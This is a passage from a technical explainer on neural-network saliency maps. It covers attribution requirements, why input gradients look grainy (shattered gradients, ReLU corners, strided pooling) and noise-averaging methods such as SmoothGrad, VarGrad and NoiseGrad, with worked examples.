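Sundararajan and colleagues generalized the one-ReLU example into a requirement they called "sensitivity". If an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must be responsible for the difference, so a sound attribution must give it a non-zero score. The name is confusing because raw gradients measure sensitivity in the ordinary sense but fail the requirement. In the example, the input 2 and the baseline 0 have outputs of 1 and 0, but the gradient at 2 is zero.

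The argument works for any score that represents a share of the difference between two outputs. But a gradient measures the effect of small changes in the input, and at x = 2 any change smaller than 1, in either direction, leaves the output at 1, so the correct gradient is zero. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes that the two quantities have different units, since a sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input and an attribution is an amount of output. The mistake is to assume that the model ignored a pixel because it is dark in a gradient map.

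The attribution depends on the baseline. In the one-ReLU example, if the baseline is x = 1.5, where the output is also 1, the feature's attribution is zero and agrees with the gradient. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a feature that happens to have the baseline value can't be distinguished from a missing one. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel in a photograph of a black cat has this problem. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) nevertheless counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because it makes clear what question the user is asking.

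No map can fully answer both questions. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that, for functions made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks, a saliency map cannot in general both depend only on the piece that contains the input and hold enough information to recover the output. A linear function of D features has D weights and a constant, but the map has only D scores. The paper's method therefore also scores the constants. In the one-ReLU example at x = 2, it assigns the whole output to the constant 1 and nothing to x. This describes the local calculation accurately, but the same constant is present at x = 0, where the output is 0, so it cannot explain why the two outputs differ.

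The sensitivity requirement applies only when a single feature differs from the baseline, so redundant features need a stronger requirement. One candidate is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), that difference is 1. If interchangeable features must also have equal scores, x1 and x2 each get 1/2.

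Edin and colleagues compare this situation to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have killed him. Stopping one soldier at a time makes both look innocent, and only stopping both reveals their responsibility. Edin and colleagues add that the right calculation depends on the causal question. If the change of interest would affect only one of the redundant parts, the right measure is that part's individual effect, which is zero. Tests of redundancy also need a control. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) used images with two patches, either of which was enough to produce the output. Most methods gave credit to both, but guided backpropagation also gave credit to a patch that had no effect.

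Finite-difference methods such as DeepLIFT replace each unit's slope with the change in its output from the baseline divided by the change in its input, so a signal can pass through a unit that is locally flat. Path methods such as Integrated Gradients average the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, including the steep part before the output levels off, and multiply that average by the feature's change. Both give x a score of 1 in the one-ReLU example.

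A method can meet the sensitivity requirement and still give a score of zero to a feature that matters. An example is min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Setting x2 to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0, but x1 is smaller than x2 all along the straight path from the baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives x1 the full score of 1 and x2 nothing. This does not break the requirement, because both features differ from the baseline. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective", and Sarpong and Commey likewise argue that which attribution is correct usually depends on which requirements one prefers.

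## Why input gradients look noisy

A vanilla gradient map of a photograph usually looks grainy. Bright and dark pixels alternate without an obvious pattern, and many of the bright ones lie on nothing that a person would pick out. Researchers call this noise, but the word covers three separate claims:

- The gradient varies sharply between nearby inputs, so an invisible change to the photograph gives a different map.
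- The gradient varies sharply between neighbouring pixels of a single map, which is the visible grain.
- The gradient is uninformative about how the network classifies.

Graininess, abrupt changes between inputs, and inaccuracy are separate properties of a saliency map. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, but if its weights alternate between 1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, its map is a checkerboard, which is as grainy as a map can be and still describes the model perfectly. If a model's output is instead a rapidly oscillating function of the average brightness, every pixel has the same derivative, so each map is a uniform gray, but the value changes abruptly from one input to the next.

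### One pixel along an invisible path

Smilkov and colleagues tested whether the gradient varies between nearby inputs. They added one sample of Gaussian noise to a photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.01, too little for a person to notice. They then moved in small steps from the original to the noisy copy and computed the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of one pixel. To check that any changes were large enough to matter, they divided each derivative by the largest entry in the gradient for the same image. All three ratios fluctuated strongly along the path, although the network classified every image on it correctly.

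Smilkov and colleagues argued that usual training methods give no reason to expect smooth derivatives. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps where a unit switches on or off, and even a very short path can cross many of these boundaries. They called this explanation a conjecture, and the plot only illustrates it for one pixel of one photograph in one direction. The plotted value is a ratio, so it can also change because the largest entry in the gradient changed. The plot alone also doesn't explain why the maps look grainy, because the derivatives of neighbouring pixels could rise and fall together.

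Later papers often state the conjecture as fact. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes the abrupt changes as often meaningless artefacts of piecewise linearity. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), which concerns weather forecasting, attributes noisy maps to "shattered gradients", a term from research on training very deep networks.

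### Shattered gradients

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) first examined the derivatives of untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk. Moving the input switches units on one at a time, and each adds its own weight to the derivative, so neighbouring inputs have similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivative resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. A 50-layer residual network, which has skip connections that add a layer's input to its output, fell in between.

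A path runs from an input through one unit in each hidden layer to the output, and its weight is the product of the connection weights along it. The derivative of the output with respect to that input is the sum of the weights of all active paths from the input, meaning those on which every hidden unit is active. In the small network from the first section, x1 reaches the logit of class A through h1, h2 and h3, and these paths have weights 1, −2 and −1. Since h3 is inactive, the derivative is 1 − 2 = −1.

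For a plain network of L layers with N units each, the argument has three steps.

1. The starting weights are random and independent, with mean zero and variance 2/N, a standard choice for ReLU networks. If half the units in each layer are active, there are (N/2)^L active paths.
2. The weight of each path has variance (2/N)^L, and the weights of different paths are uncorrelated. The variance of the derivative is therefore (N/2)^L × (2/N)^L = 1.
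3. Only paths that are active for both of two inputs contribute to the covariance of their derivatives. If a quarter of the units in each layer are active for both, as with independent coin flips, there are (N/4)^L such paths. The covariance is (N/4)^L × (2/N)^L = 1/2^L.

Because the variance is 1, the correlation is also 1/2^L, which is about 0.001 for ten layers. Each extra layer halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common.

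A skip connection lets the signal through for every input. Each layer then multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + 1/2, so the correlation is (3/4)^L, which still falls exponentially. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard spread across a batch of inputs, slows the fall much more. The sum carried by the skip connections grows from layer to layer, while normalization keeps each new contribution the same size, so later layers change the total less and less. Multiplying the contributions by a factor β below 1 weakens them further, and the correlation then falls roughly as 1/(β√L).

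| Untrained network | Correlation of gradients | Value for 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2^L | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Residual, no batch normalization | (3/4)^L | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 1 | about 1/(β√L) | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 0.1 | about 1/(β√L) | 0.7 |

The last formula gives only the trend. For 100 layers and β = 0.1, it would give a correlation of exactly 1, but the full calculation gives a variance of 1.99 and a covariance of about 1.41, so the correlation is about 0.7.

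The coin-flip assumption suits unrelated inputs better than nearly identical ones, which activate almost the same units, but the same counting argument works for any overlap. If a share q of the units active for one input is also active for the other, the correlation between their gradients in a plain network with L layers is q^L. With q = 0.95, fifty layers reduce it to about 0.08. Depth can therefore turn a small difference in active units into a large difference between gradients, which fits the fluctuations that Smilkov and colleagues plotted.

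### What carries over to trained networks

All of this theory concerns networks at initialization, when the weights are random. Balduzzi and colleagues also examined untrained convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10 photographs. In plain networks, the similarities between the gradients of different photographs disappeared with depth, but in a 50-layer residual network they remained visible. They expected shattering to decrease during training and left its effect on training as an open problem.

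The formulas therefore can't predict how similar the gradients of a trained classifier are. The derivative of a trained ReLU network is still a sum over active paths and jumps when units switch on or off. But training makes the weights depend on one another, so the paths no longer cancel as independent random numbers would. Many image classifiers also have skip connections and batch normalization, the combination for which the theory predicts the least shattering.

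Some of the initial randomness can survive training. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies networks whose training data lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of the input space. Gradient descent changes the weights of a first-layer unit only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so the component of those weights perpendicular to the data keeps its random starting value unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) draws on this line of work to argue, with a proof for two-layer networks, that two networks trained in the same way from different starting weights should have almost uncorrelated gradients in directions that lead away from the data.

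Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so photographs vary little in directions that change each pixel independently, although they do not lie in a flat subspace. By analogy with data that do, some of the grain in a trained network's map is probably left over from its random starting weights, though we can't calculate how much from the theory.

### From sharp transitions to grain

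Variation between inputs and variation between pixels are different things, so a theory of noisy maps has to connect them. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, proposed a connection based on Fourier analysis, which describes a map as a sum of waves. Broad patches correspond to low spatial frequencies and pixel-to-pixel changes to high ones. The power spectrum S(ω) records how strong each frequency ω is, and the group summarised it with a single number, the expected frequency:

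EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

When S is scaled to a total of one, this is the average frequency weighted by power. A map with 80% of its power at 10 cycles per image and 20% at 100 has an expected frequency of 28 cycles per image, and an even split raises it to 55. The researchers replaced the gradient values with their ranks before the calculation so the result would not depend on the gradient's size.

A network also has its own spectrum, which describes how abruptly its output changes as the pixel values change. Differentiation multiplies each wave by its frequency, which makes fine ripples in the output more prominent, as Mehrpanah and colleagues show in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025). They argue that if neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as in photographs, the high-frequency end of the network's spectrum determines that of the map's spectrum. Networks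 whose output changes more abruptly should therefore have grainier maps.

One argument replaces the trained network with a kernel method, whose output is a weighted sum of the input image's similarities to the training images. For ReLU networks, the similarity behaves roughly like exp(−|d|), where d is the difference between the input and a training image. This function has a sharp peak at d = 0, where its slope jumps from 1 to −1. Along a row of pixels, the input is brighter than a training image in some places and darker in others. Wherever this difference changes sign, the gradient changes abruptly between neighbouring pixels. With a smooth similarity such as exp(−d²), the gradient would change gradually at those points.

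The derivation considers one training image, treats the row as continuous and ignores sharp edges in the photograph. Mehrpanah and colleagues themselves advise caution where kernel theory is a poor guide to real networks. Their experiments are more convincing. They replaced the ReLU with the softplus function,

softplus(t) = (1/s) ln(1 + exp(s × t))

which is a ReLU with a rounded corner. The larger s is, the sharper the corner. They trained otherwise identical convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and two image sizes of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With ten random starts per dataset, the expected frequency rose with s every time. On Imagenette it was 0.390 for the ReLU network, in the paper's units, and 0.202 for softplus with s = 0.9. Averaging the ReLU network's gradients over noisy inputs lowered its value only to 0.286. Since the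 networks differed only in their activation function, the sharp corner of the ReLU must cause much of the grain in networks of this kind.

These were small networks of three to five layers, without skip connections or batch normalization. The researchers stopped training early, at 60% accuracy on Imagenette, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on Fashion-MNIST, to compare networks of similar ability. When they let training on Imagenette continue for about 200 epochs (passes through the data), the trend was less clear and the smoother networks were less accurate. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the loss of high-frequency information. It could also partly reflect the starting weights, since people have had far more practice choosing these for ReLU networks.

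The prediction failed for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines them through attention. The transformer's expected frequency was 0.239 with ReLUs and 0.248 with GELU, a smooth alternative. Its design evidently mattered more than the activation function.

In further experiments, depth had little effect on the high-frequency power of the maps, skip connections increased it slightly and batch normalization increased it considerably. These results appear to contradict the shattering theory of Balduzzi's group, and Mehrpanah and colleagues leave the discrepancy to future research. But Balduzzi's group compared the gradients of different inputs in untrained networks, whereas these experiments compared the pixels within each map of a trained network. A network's gradients can be stable across inputs even when each map is grainy, as in the linear checkerboard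 model, so skip connections don't guarantee a smooth map.

### Grain from pooling and strides

Layers that shrink the image also add noise to the gradient. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its window two pixels at a time, so a window three pixels wide covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixel 3 is in two windows, but pixel 4 is in only one. If all weights and backward signals equal 1, the gradient along the row alternates between 2 and 1. In two dimensions, some pixels lie in four windows and others in only one, which produces a checkerboard.

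Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, explained this pattern while studying image generators, which use the same operation in their forward pass. A window width divisible by the stride avoids the uneven overlap. A network could also learn weights that compensate for it, but the weights learned in their experiments did not fully do so.

Max-pooling has a similar effect, because only the largest value in each group receives a backward signal. That value can be in any position, so the resulting pattern is less regular than a checkerboard. Average pooling outputs the mean of the group, so it divides the signal equally among the values.

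In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured these effects by following the gradient backwards through ResNet-50, layer by layer. High-frequency power jumped wherever the network had shrunk the image and stayed fairly level in between. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern, so the architecture causes it. A version with average pooling in place of max-pooling and strided convolutions had much less high-frequency power, though some remained. VGG16, an older classifier, gave similar results, and reducing the stride of its max-pooling layers from 2 to 1 also reduced the high frequencies.

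### Should the grain stay in the map?

Backpropagation computes the derivative exactly, so the grain is a real property of the network rather than a calculation error. If uneven overlap gives one pixel four times the derivative of its neighbour, the score responds four times as strongly to a small change in that pixel, although Odena and colleagues regard the difference as basically arbitrary.

The best evidence that the grain reflects real behaviour comes from images made to follow it. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), researchers start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image along the gradient to activate a chosen unit. The image fills with high-frequency patterns that do not occur in real photographs, yet the network responds to them strongly. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a wrong answer. AIhub's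 *High frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks* (2020) also links adversarial vulnerability to fine detail in images, which smooth convolution weights largely ignore. Networks trained to resist such attacks can have more structured maps, as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* notes. The grain is therefore connected to a weakness that attackers can use, and a map without it would hide that weakness. Mehrpanah and colleagues similarly warn that smoothing can produce the same explanation for models that behave differently.

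Muzellec and colleagues instead concluded that the gradient's high frequencies carry no useful information. They removed these frequencies and used the rest of the gradient in a first-order Taylor expansion to predict how the output would change. The error stayed close to that of the full gradient, even when only very low frequencies remained. Gradients made of zeros, shuffled values or random noise gave larger errors.

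That conclusion depends on which input changes the test includes. In the Taylor expansion, each frequency in the gradient interacts only with the same frequency in the input change. Brightening the whole image evenly involves no high frequencies, so it can't reveal sensitivity to them, but an adversarial change can.

The group also scored maps by deleting pixels from a photograph, or inserting them into a blank image, in order of their saliency. Removing the high frequencies raised the score of vanilla gradient maps on ResNet-50 from 0.18 to 0.28. The group had chosen the cut-off frequency to maximise this score on a different set of photographs. On a second measure, which compares the map with the effect of replacing random sets of pixels, the score fell from 0.40 to 0.39. They attribute this to a bias in the measure, because random grainy maps scored 0.31 on it and random smooth ones only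 0.14. Smoothness does not guarantee a high score on the first measure, since occlusion maps are smooth and reached only 0.20. The benefit was also smaller for a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling. Both measures test large changes to the image, so a better score means that the map is a better guide to which regions matter, but it is little evidence about sensitivity to small changes.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, attribute the noise to the all-or-nothing decisions of ReLUs and max-pooling. They soften these decisions only in the backward pass, so the network's predictions stay the same, but the map no longer shows the derivative of the score. At a ReLU, they multiply the signal by a number between 0 and 1 instead of passing or blocking it. This number increases with the sum going into the unit and approximates the unit's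 average slope over nearby inputs. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, replacing gradients with these softened signals, alone or within other methods, improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons of faithfulness, stability and localisation.

The grain is worth keeping for a user who wants to know which small changes could alter the output. There is a good case for removing it when the goal is to find the parts of a photograph that the network used to recognise an object, because pooling and strides produce much of it even in an untrained network. But the lower accuracy of the softplus networks is a reason not to dismiss all fine detail as useless. One way to investigate a pattern is to retrain the network from different starting weights. If the pattern changes, the data probably didn't require the network to learn it. If it stays, it could still be an artefact, because strides produce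 the same checkerboard in both maps.

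## SmoothGrad and other averages over noisy inputs

If an invisible change to a photograph can alter its gradient map, part of the map depends on incidental details of the pixel values. Smilkov and colleagues proposed removing this part by averaging the gradients at many slightly altered copies of the photograph. Their method, SmoothGrad, has four steps.

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of copies n.
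2. Make n copies of the input. To every feature of every copy, add an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
3. Compute the input gradient of the same class score at each copy.
4. Average the n gradients, feature by feature.

With M(x) for the input gradient at x, the formula is

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + ε_i), where ε_i ~ N(0, σ²I)

The method doesn't change the network, and it uses the same target class for every noisy copy, even if the network classifies some of them differently. Each copy needs one forward and one backward pass, so a map from 50 copies takes 50 times as much computation as a vanilla gradient map.

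### Settings and evidence

Smilkov and colleagues expressed σ as a percentage of the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values. With the Inception classifier, noise levels between 10% and 20% gave fairly sharp maps that still followed the structure of the photograph. For pixel values from 0 to 255, that is a standard deviation of about 25 to 51, so the noise is easy to see. The best level varied between photographs. The maps became smoother as n grew but changed little beyond 50 noisy copies.

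The evidence was only visual, because the group had no correct maps to compare with. From a random sample of 200 photographs, they judged that SmoothGrad highlighted the object more coherently than vanilla gradients or Integrated Gradients, especially against a uniform background. For photographs with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they subtracted one class's map from the other's, and SmoothGrad seemed to separate the objects best. Adding noise to the images during training also made the maps cleaner, and combining this with SmoothGrad worked better than either alone. The group acknowledged that SmoothGrad might help for some reason other than fluctuating gradients, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

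Later researchers have mostly kept these settings. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) used 50 copies with noise at 15% of the range, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* used 50 copies at 10%. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried a wider range, with σ from 0.02 to 0.30 and 20 to 300 copies.

The recommended noise is much stronger than the invisible noise in the one-pixel plot that motivated the method. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found in *NoiseGrad* that noise at 10% to 20% of the range pushes images across the boundary between classes and significantly lowers the network's accuracy. The average therefore does more than smooth out small fluctuations in the gradient, because it includes gradients from noisy copies that the network misclassifies.

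### The gradient of a blurred model

With an unlimited number of copies, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of another function, the average output of the network over noisy versions of the input:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)] = ∫ f(x + e) p(e) de

Here p is the density of the Gaussian noise. The function f_σ is a blurred version of the model. (The photograph itself isn't blurred in the usual sense, since the noise changes each pixel independently.) The density does not depend on x, so differentiating both sides with respect to x affects only f:

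∇f_σ(x) = ∫ ∇f(x + e) p(e) de = E[∇f(x + ε)]

The right-hand side is the expected SmoothGrad map. Moving the derivative inside the integral is valid for a ReLU network because its output is continuous and its slopes are bounded. The inputs where the gradient does not exist have probability zero.

Sarpong and Commey point out that the identity holds only for signed gradients. If a user takes absolute values before averaging, positive and negative derivatives can no longer cancel, and the result is not the gradient of the blurred model. Sarpong and Commey's own survey defines SmoothGrad with the absolute values inside the average, whereas Smilkov and colleagues' formula averages signed derivatives, so a user has to check which version a program computes. Taking absolute values after averaging, for display, does not cause this problem.

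A function of one variable shows how much the order matters:

f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x) stays within 0.1 of x, but its gradient, 1 + 10 cos(100x), ranges from −9 to 11. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the cosine term by exp(−100²σ²/2). For σ = 0.05 this factor is exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, so the expected SmoothGrad value is almost exactly 1 at every x. Averaging the absolute value of the gradient instead gives about 6.4.

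An average over 50 copies is still far from this ideal. The gradient at a random copy has a variance of about 50, so its standard deviation is about 7.1. Averaging 50 copies divides that by √50 and leaves a typical error of 1, as large as the slope itself. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 5,000 copies. Going from 50 copies to 100 removes only 29% of the remaining random error, which is hard to see. So although maps hardly change visibly beyond 50 copies, they may still differ considerably from the expected map.

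SmoothGrad also helps a little with saturation. For the earlier example 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the expected average gradient is the probability that the noise pushes the input below 1, where the gradient is 1 instead of 0. This probability is 0.02 for σ = 0.5 and 0.16 for σ = 1. It approaches 0.5 as σ grows, which is half the score that Integrated Gradients gives with a baseline of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 50 copies, roughly one run in three has no copy below 1 and returns exactly zero.

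Independent noise helps even less when the saturated quantity is spread over many pixels. Suppose x in this function is the mean of 100 pixels, each equal to 2. Noise with σ = 1 in every pixel changes the mean by a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the mean would have to move ten standard deviations to reach the sloped part of the function. In practice, SmoothGrad would give all 100 pixels a score of zero, even though together they account for the whole output.

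### Squares and variances

Some researchers collect the gradients at noisy copies in the same way but summarise them differently. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each derivative before averaging. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) defined VarGrad, which records the variance of each derivative across the copies. For each feature, with g for its derivative at a noisy copy,

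SmoothGrad-Squared = E[g²]
VarGrad = E[g²] − (E[g])²

SmoothGrad-Squared therefore equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. The table gives the expected scores for three functions, including the rent model from an earlier section.

| Score | x + 0.1 sin(100x), σ = 0.05 | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, σ = 1 | Rent model: floor, terrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | −9 to 11, depending on x | 0 | 10, 20 |
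| SmoothGrad | 1 | 0.16 | 10, 20 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 51 | 0.16 | 100, 400 |
| VarGrad | 50 | 0.13 | 0, 0 |

VarGrad measures how unstable the derivative is near the input. In a linear model, VarGrad is zero for every feature, however much that feature affects the output. SmoothGrad-Squared measures the typical steepness of the output near the input. Neither shows whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

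*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reported that for many images the mean gradient is much smaller than the mean squared gradient. The SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad maps are then nearly the same, and both mostly rank pixels by how much their derivatives fluctuate. This is nearly the opposite of SmoothGrad's original aim, which was to remove that fluctuation as noise. Yet both did far better than plain SmoothGrad in the paper's retraining tests, described in a later section.

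Results labeled "SmoothGrad" can come from the squared formula, as in *NormLime* (2019), which followed a default implementation that uses it. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) gives both formulas and compares their maps. It also notes that averaging over noisy inputs works with any explanation method, not only with gradients. Smilkov and colleagues had already combined it with Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation.

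### Noise on the weights

Bykov and colleagues suspected that SmoothGrad works partly because its strong noise moves some noisy copies of the input to the boundary between classes, where the output is steepest. Their alternative, NoiseGrad, moves the boundary instead by changing the network's weights. It multiplies each weight by its own random factor, with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, computes the gradient at the original input, and averages the gradients over many such altered networks.

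For a single unit in the first layer, multiplying the weights by random factors resembles noise on the input. The unit computes a sum of terms w_i x_i, and multiplying w_i by a factor has the same effect on that sum as multiplying x_i by it. But each unit gets its own factors, pixels with value zero receive no noise, and the deeper layers change as well.

The group recommends raising σ until the network has lost about 5% of its advantage over guessing. A ten-class network with 90% accuracy is 80 percentage points above the 10% expected by chance, so this σ would lower its accuracy by about 4 points, to 86%. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the input, each at half its usual level.

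The researchers tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto randomly chosen photographs, so only the digit could be evidence for the class. The table gives averages over 256 test images for a small residual network. Localisation measures how well the highest-scoring pixels match the digit's position. Faithfulness compares the map with the effect of replacing sets of pixels, and instability is the largest change in the map after a slight change to the input.

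| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 |

SmoothGrad alone brought most of the improvement in localisation, while noise on the weights mainly made the maps steadier. Faithfulness, the measure that bears most directly on how the network uses the pixels, improved only a little. SmoothGrad did not help every network. For VGG16, it scored 0.963 on another measure of how highly the digit's pixels rank, slightly below the vanilla gradient's 0.967.

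NoiseGrad measures the average sensitivity of slightly altered versions of the trained network. Bykov and colleagues regard these versions as a rough sample of the networks that would also fit the training data. If they are right, the map shows what such networks have in common, which is useful for studying the task but less useful for finding a flaw specific to one network.

### Higher-order derivatives

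Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, analysed SmoothGrad and VarGrad by expanding the gradient in a Taylor series around the original input. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so its odd powers average to zero. With a single feature, the series begin

SmoothGrad ≈ f′(x) + (σ²/2) f⁽³⁾(x) + (σ⁴/8) f⁽⁵⁾(x) + …
VarGrad ≈ σ² (f″(x))² + …

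where f⁽³⁾ and f⁽⁵⁾ are the third and fifth derivatives. SmoothGrad is the vanilla gradient plus terms in higher derivatives, and VarGrad contains no gradient term at all. The group drew two conclusions: that VarGrad is independent of the gradient, and that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, because no term in its series represents smoothing.

The result for VarGrad is correct in the sense that adding a linear function to the model shifts the gradient by the same amount at every input, which leaves the variance unchanged. But VarGrad still depends on how gradients at nearby inputs differ.

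The conclusion about SmoothGrad does not follow, because the added terms are the smoothing. For x + 0.1 sin(100x) with σ = 0.05, the series multiplies the ripple 10 cos(100x) by

1 − 12.5 + 12.5²/2 − 12.5³/6 + …

which is the series for exp(−12.5). The terms grow to about 30,000 before they shrink, and they cancel almost perfectly. Together they remove the ripple, although none of them looks like a smoothing operation by itself.

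The analysis also assumes a function with many derivatives, which a ReLU network does not have. At x = 2, every derivative of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is zero, so the series gives a SmoothGrad value of zero for any σ. The true value for σ = 1 is 0.16, because the noise moves some inputs past the corner at x = 1, which the derivatives at x = 2 do not reflect. Seo and colleagues replied, correctly, that a smooth function can approximate any such network. But near a sharp corner the approximation needs enormous higher derivatives, and the first few terms of the series then reveal little about the SmoothGrad value. They also cautiously proposed that higher derivatives may be connected with good explanations, but did not test this because computing the terms for a real network is impractical.

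### A linear fit to noisy outputs

LIME is a widely used explanation method that needs no gradients. It alters the input many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them, usually a linear one whose coefficients become the explanation. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a version for continuous features, C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. They proved that its expected coefficients equal the expected SmoothGrad map:

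E[∂f/∂x_i (x + ε)] = cov(ε_i, f(x + ε)) / σ²

For one feature, the right-hand side is the slope of a regression line, which is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. The equality follows from Stein's lemma, which relates a function's average slope under Gaussian noise to the function's covariance with that noise. In the saturated example with σ = 1, the least-squares line through the outputs at noisy inputs around x = 2 has slope 0.16.

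A user can therefore estimate a SmoothGrad map from a model's outputs alone, even if its weights are private. The result does not apply to LIME's default form, which converts features into discrete categories. LIME can also weight the altered inputs by their distance from the original and favour models with few features.

Gradients are the more efficient route. The number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy for SmoothGrad grows, according to Agarwal and colleagues, with the logarithm of the number of features:

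n ≥ C (G/e)² ln(d/δ)

Here G is the largest possible size of the gradient, e the permitted error, d the number of features, δ the permitted chance of failure, and C a constant. For δ = 0.01, n only slightly more than doubles when d rises from 15 to the 150,528 features of a colour photograph, if G stays the same. The corresponding bound for C-LIME grows faster than d.

In experiments with small networks on bankruptcy data, online shopping data and simulated data with two features, the two methods gave very similar explanations after about 100 copies, far fewer than the bounds suggest. SmoothGrad needed fewer copies to stabilize. These networks had smooth activation functions and at most 15 input features, so the experiments are not evidence that 100 copies are enough for a deep ReLU network applied to a photograph.

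The group also proved that the expected map cannot change abruptly. If the input moves by a small distance, the map changes by at most that distance times a constant proportional to G/σ. They give the constant as G/(2σ), which is slightly too small. For f(x) = |x|, where G is 1, the blurred slope changes at about 0.8/σ at zero, more than the 0.5/σ their constant allows. The proportionality matters more than the exact constant, because it means that doubling the noise halves the limit on how fast the map can change.

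### How the noise level selects frequencies

A larger σ gives a steadier map, but it also changes which features rank highest. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* explains this by treating the network's output as a sum of waves. These waves run along a pixel's values, so a high frequency means the output rises and falls rapidly as the pixel gets brighter. The expected frequency in the previous section instead described how fine the pattern is across a map.

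Take a single wave, a sin(kx), where a is its height and k its frequency. Differentiation multiplies its height by k, as the previous section mentioned, and averaging over noise then multiplies it by exp(−k²σ²/2), which suppresses high frequencies. Together they scale the wave by

k exp(−k²σ²/2)

This factor is small for very low frequencies, peaks at k = 1/σ and falls off rapidly above that. It therefore acts as a band-pass filter, and each choice of σ shows the network's behaviour in a different frequency band.

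Changing σ can therefore reverse a ranking. Consider f(x1, x2) = sin(x1) + 0.1 sin(20x2) at the input (0, 0):

| σ | Expected score of x1 | Expected score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (vanilla gradient) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

The feature x2 ranks first until σ reaches about 0.06, and after that x1 does. Smoothing can also change a score's sign. At x = π/100, the gradient of x + 0.1 sin(100x) is −9, but the SmoothGrad value for σ = 0.05 is 1. The paper shows photographs in which the scores of many pixels change sign as σ increases.

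The paper favours squared gradients and gives a similar band-pass formula for them. The derivation assumes that the network responds linearly to the distribution of noisy inputs, which the paper calls a strong assumption. The formula fails for the rippling function because squared gradients cannot cancel, so averaging them does not filter out high frequencies. It predicts that noise with σ = 0.05 removes the ripple's contribution almost completely, but the ripple supplies 50 of the true mean squared gradient of 51.

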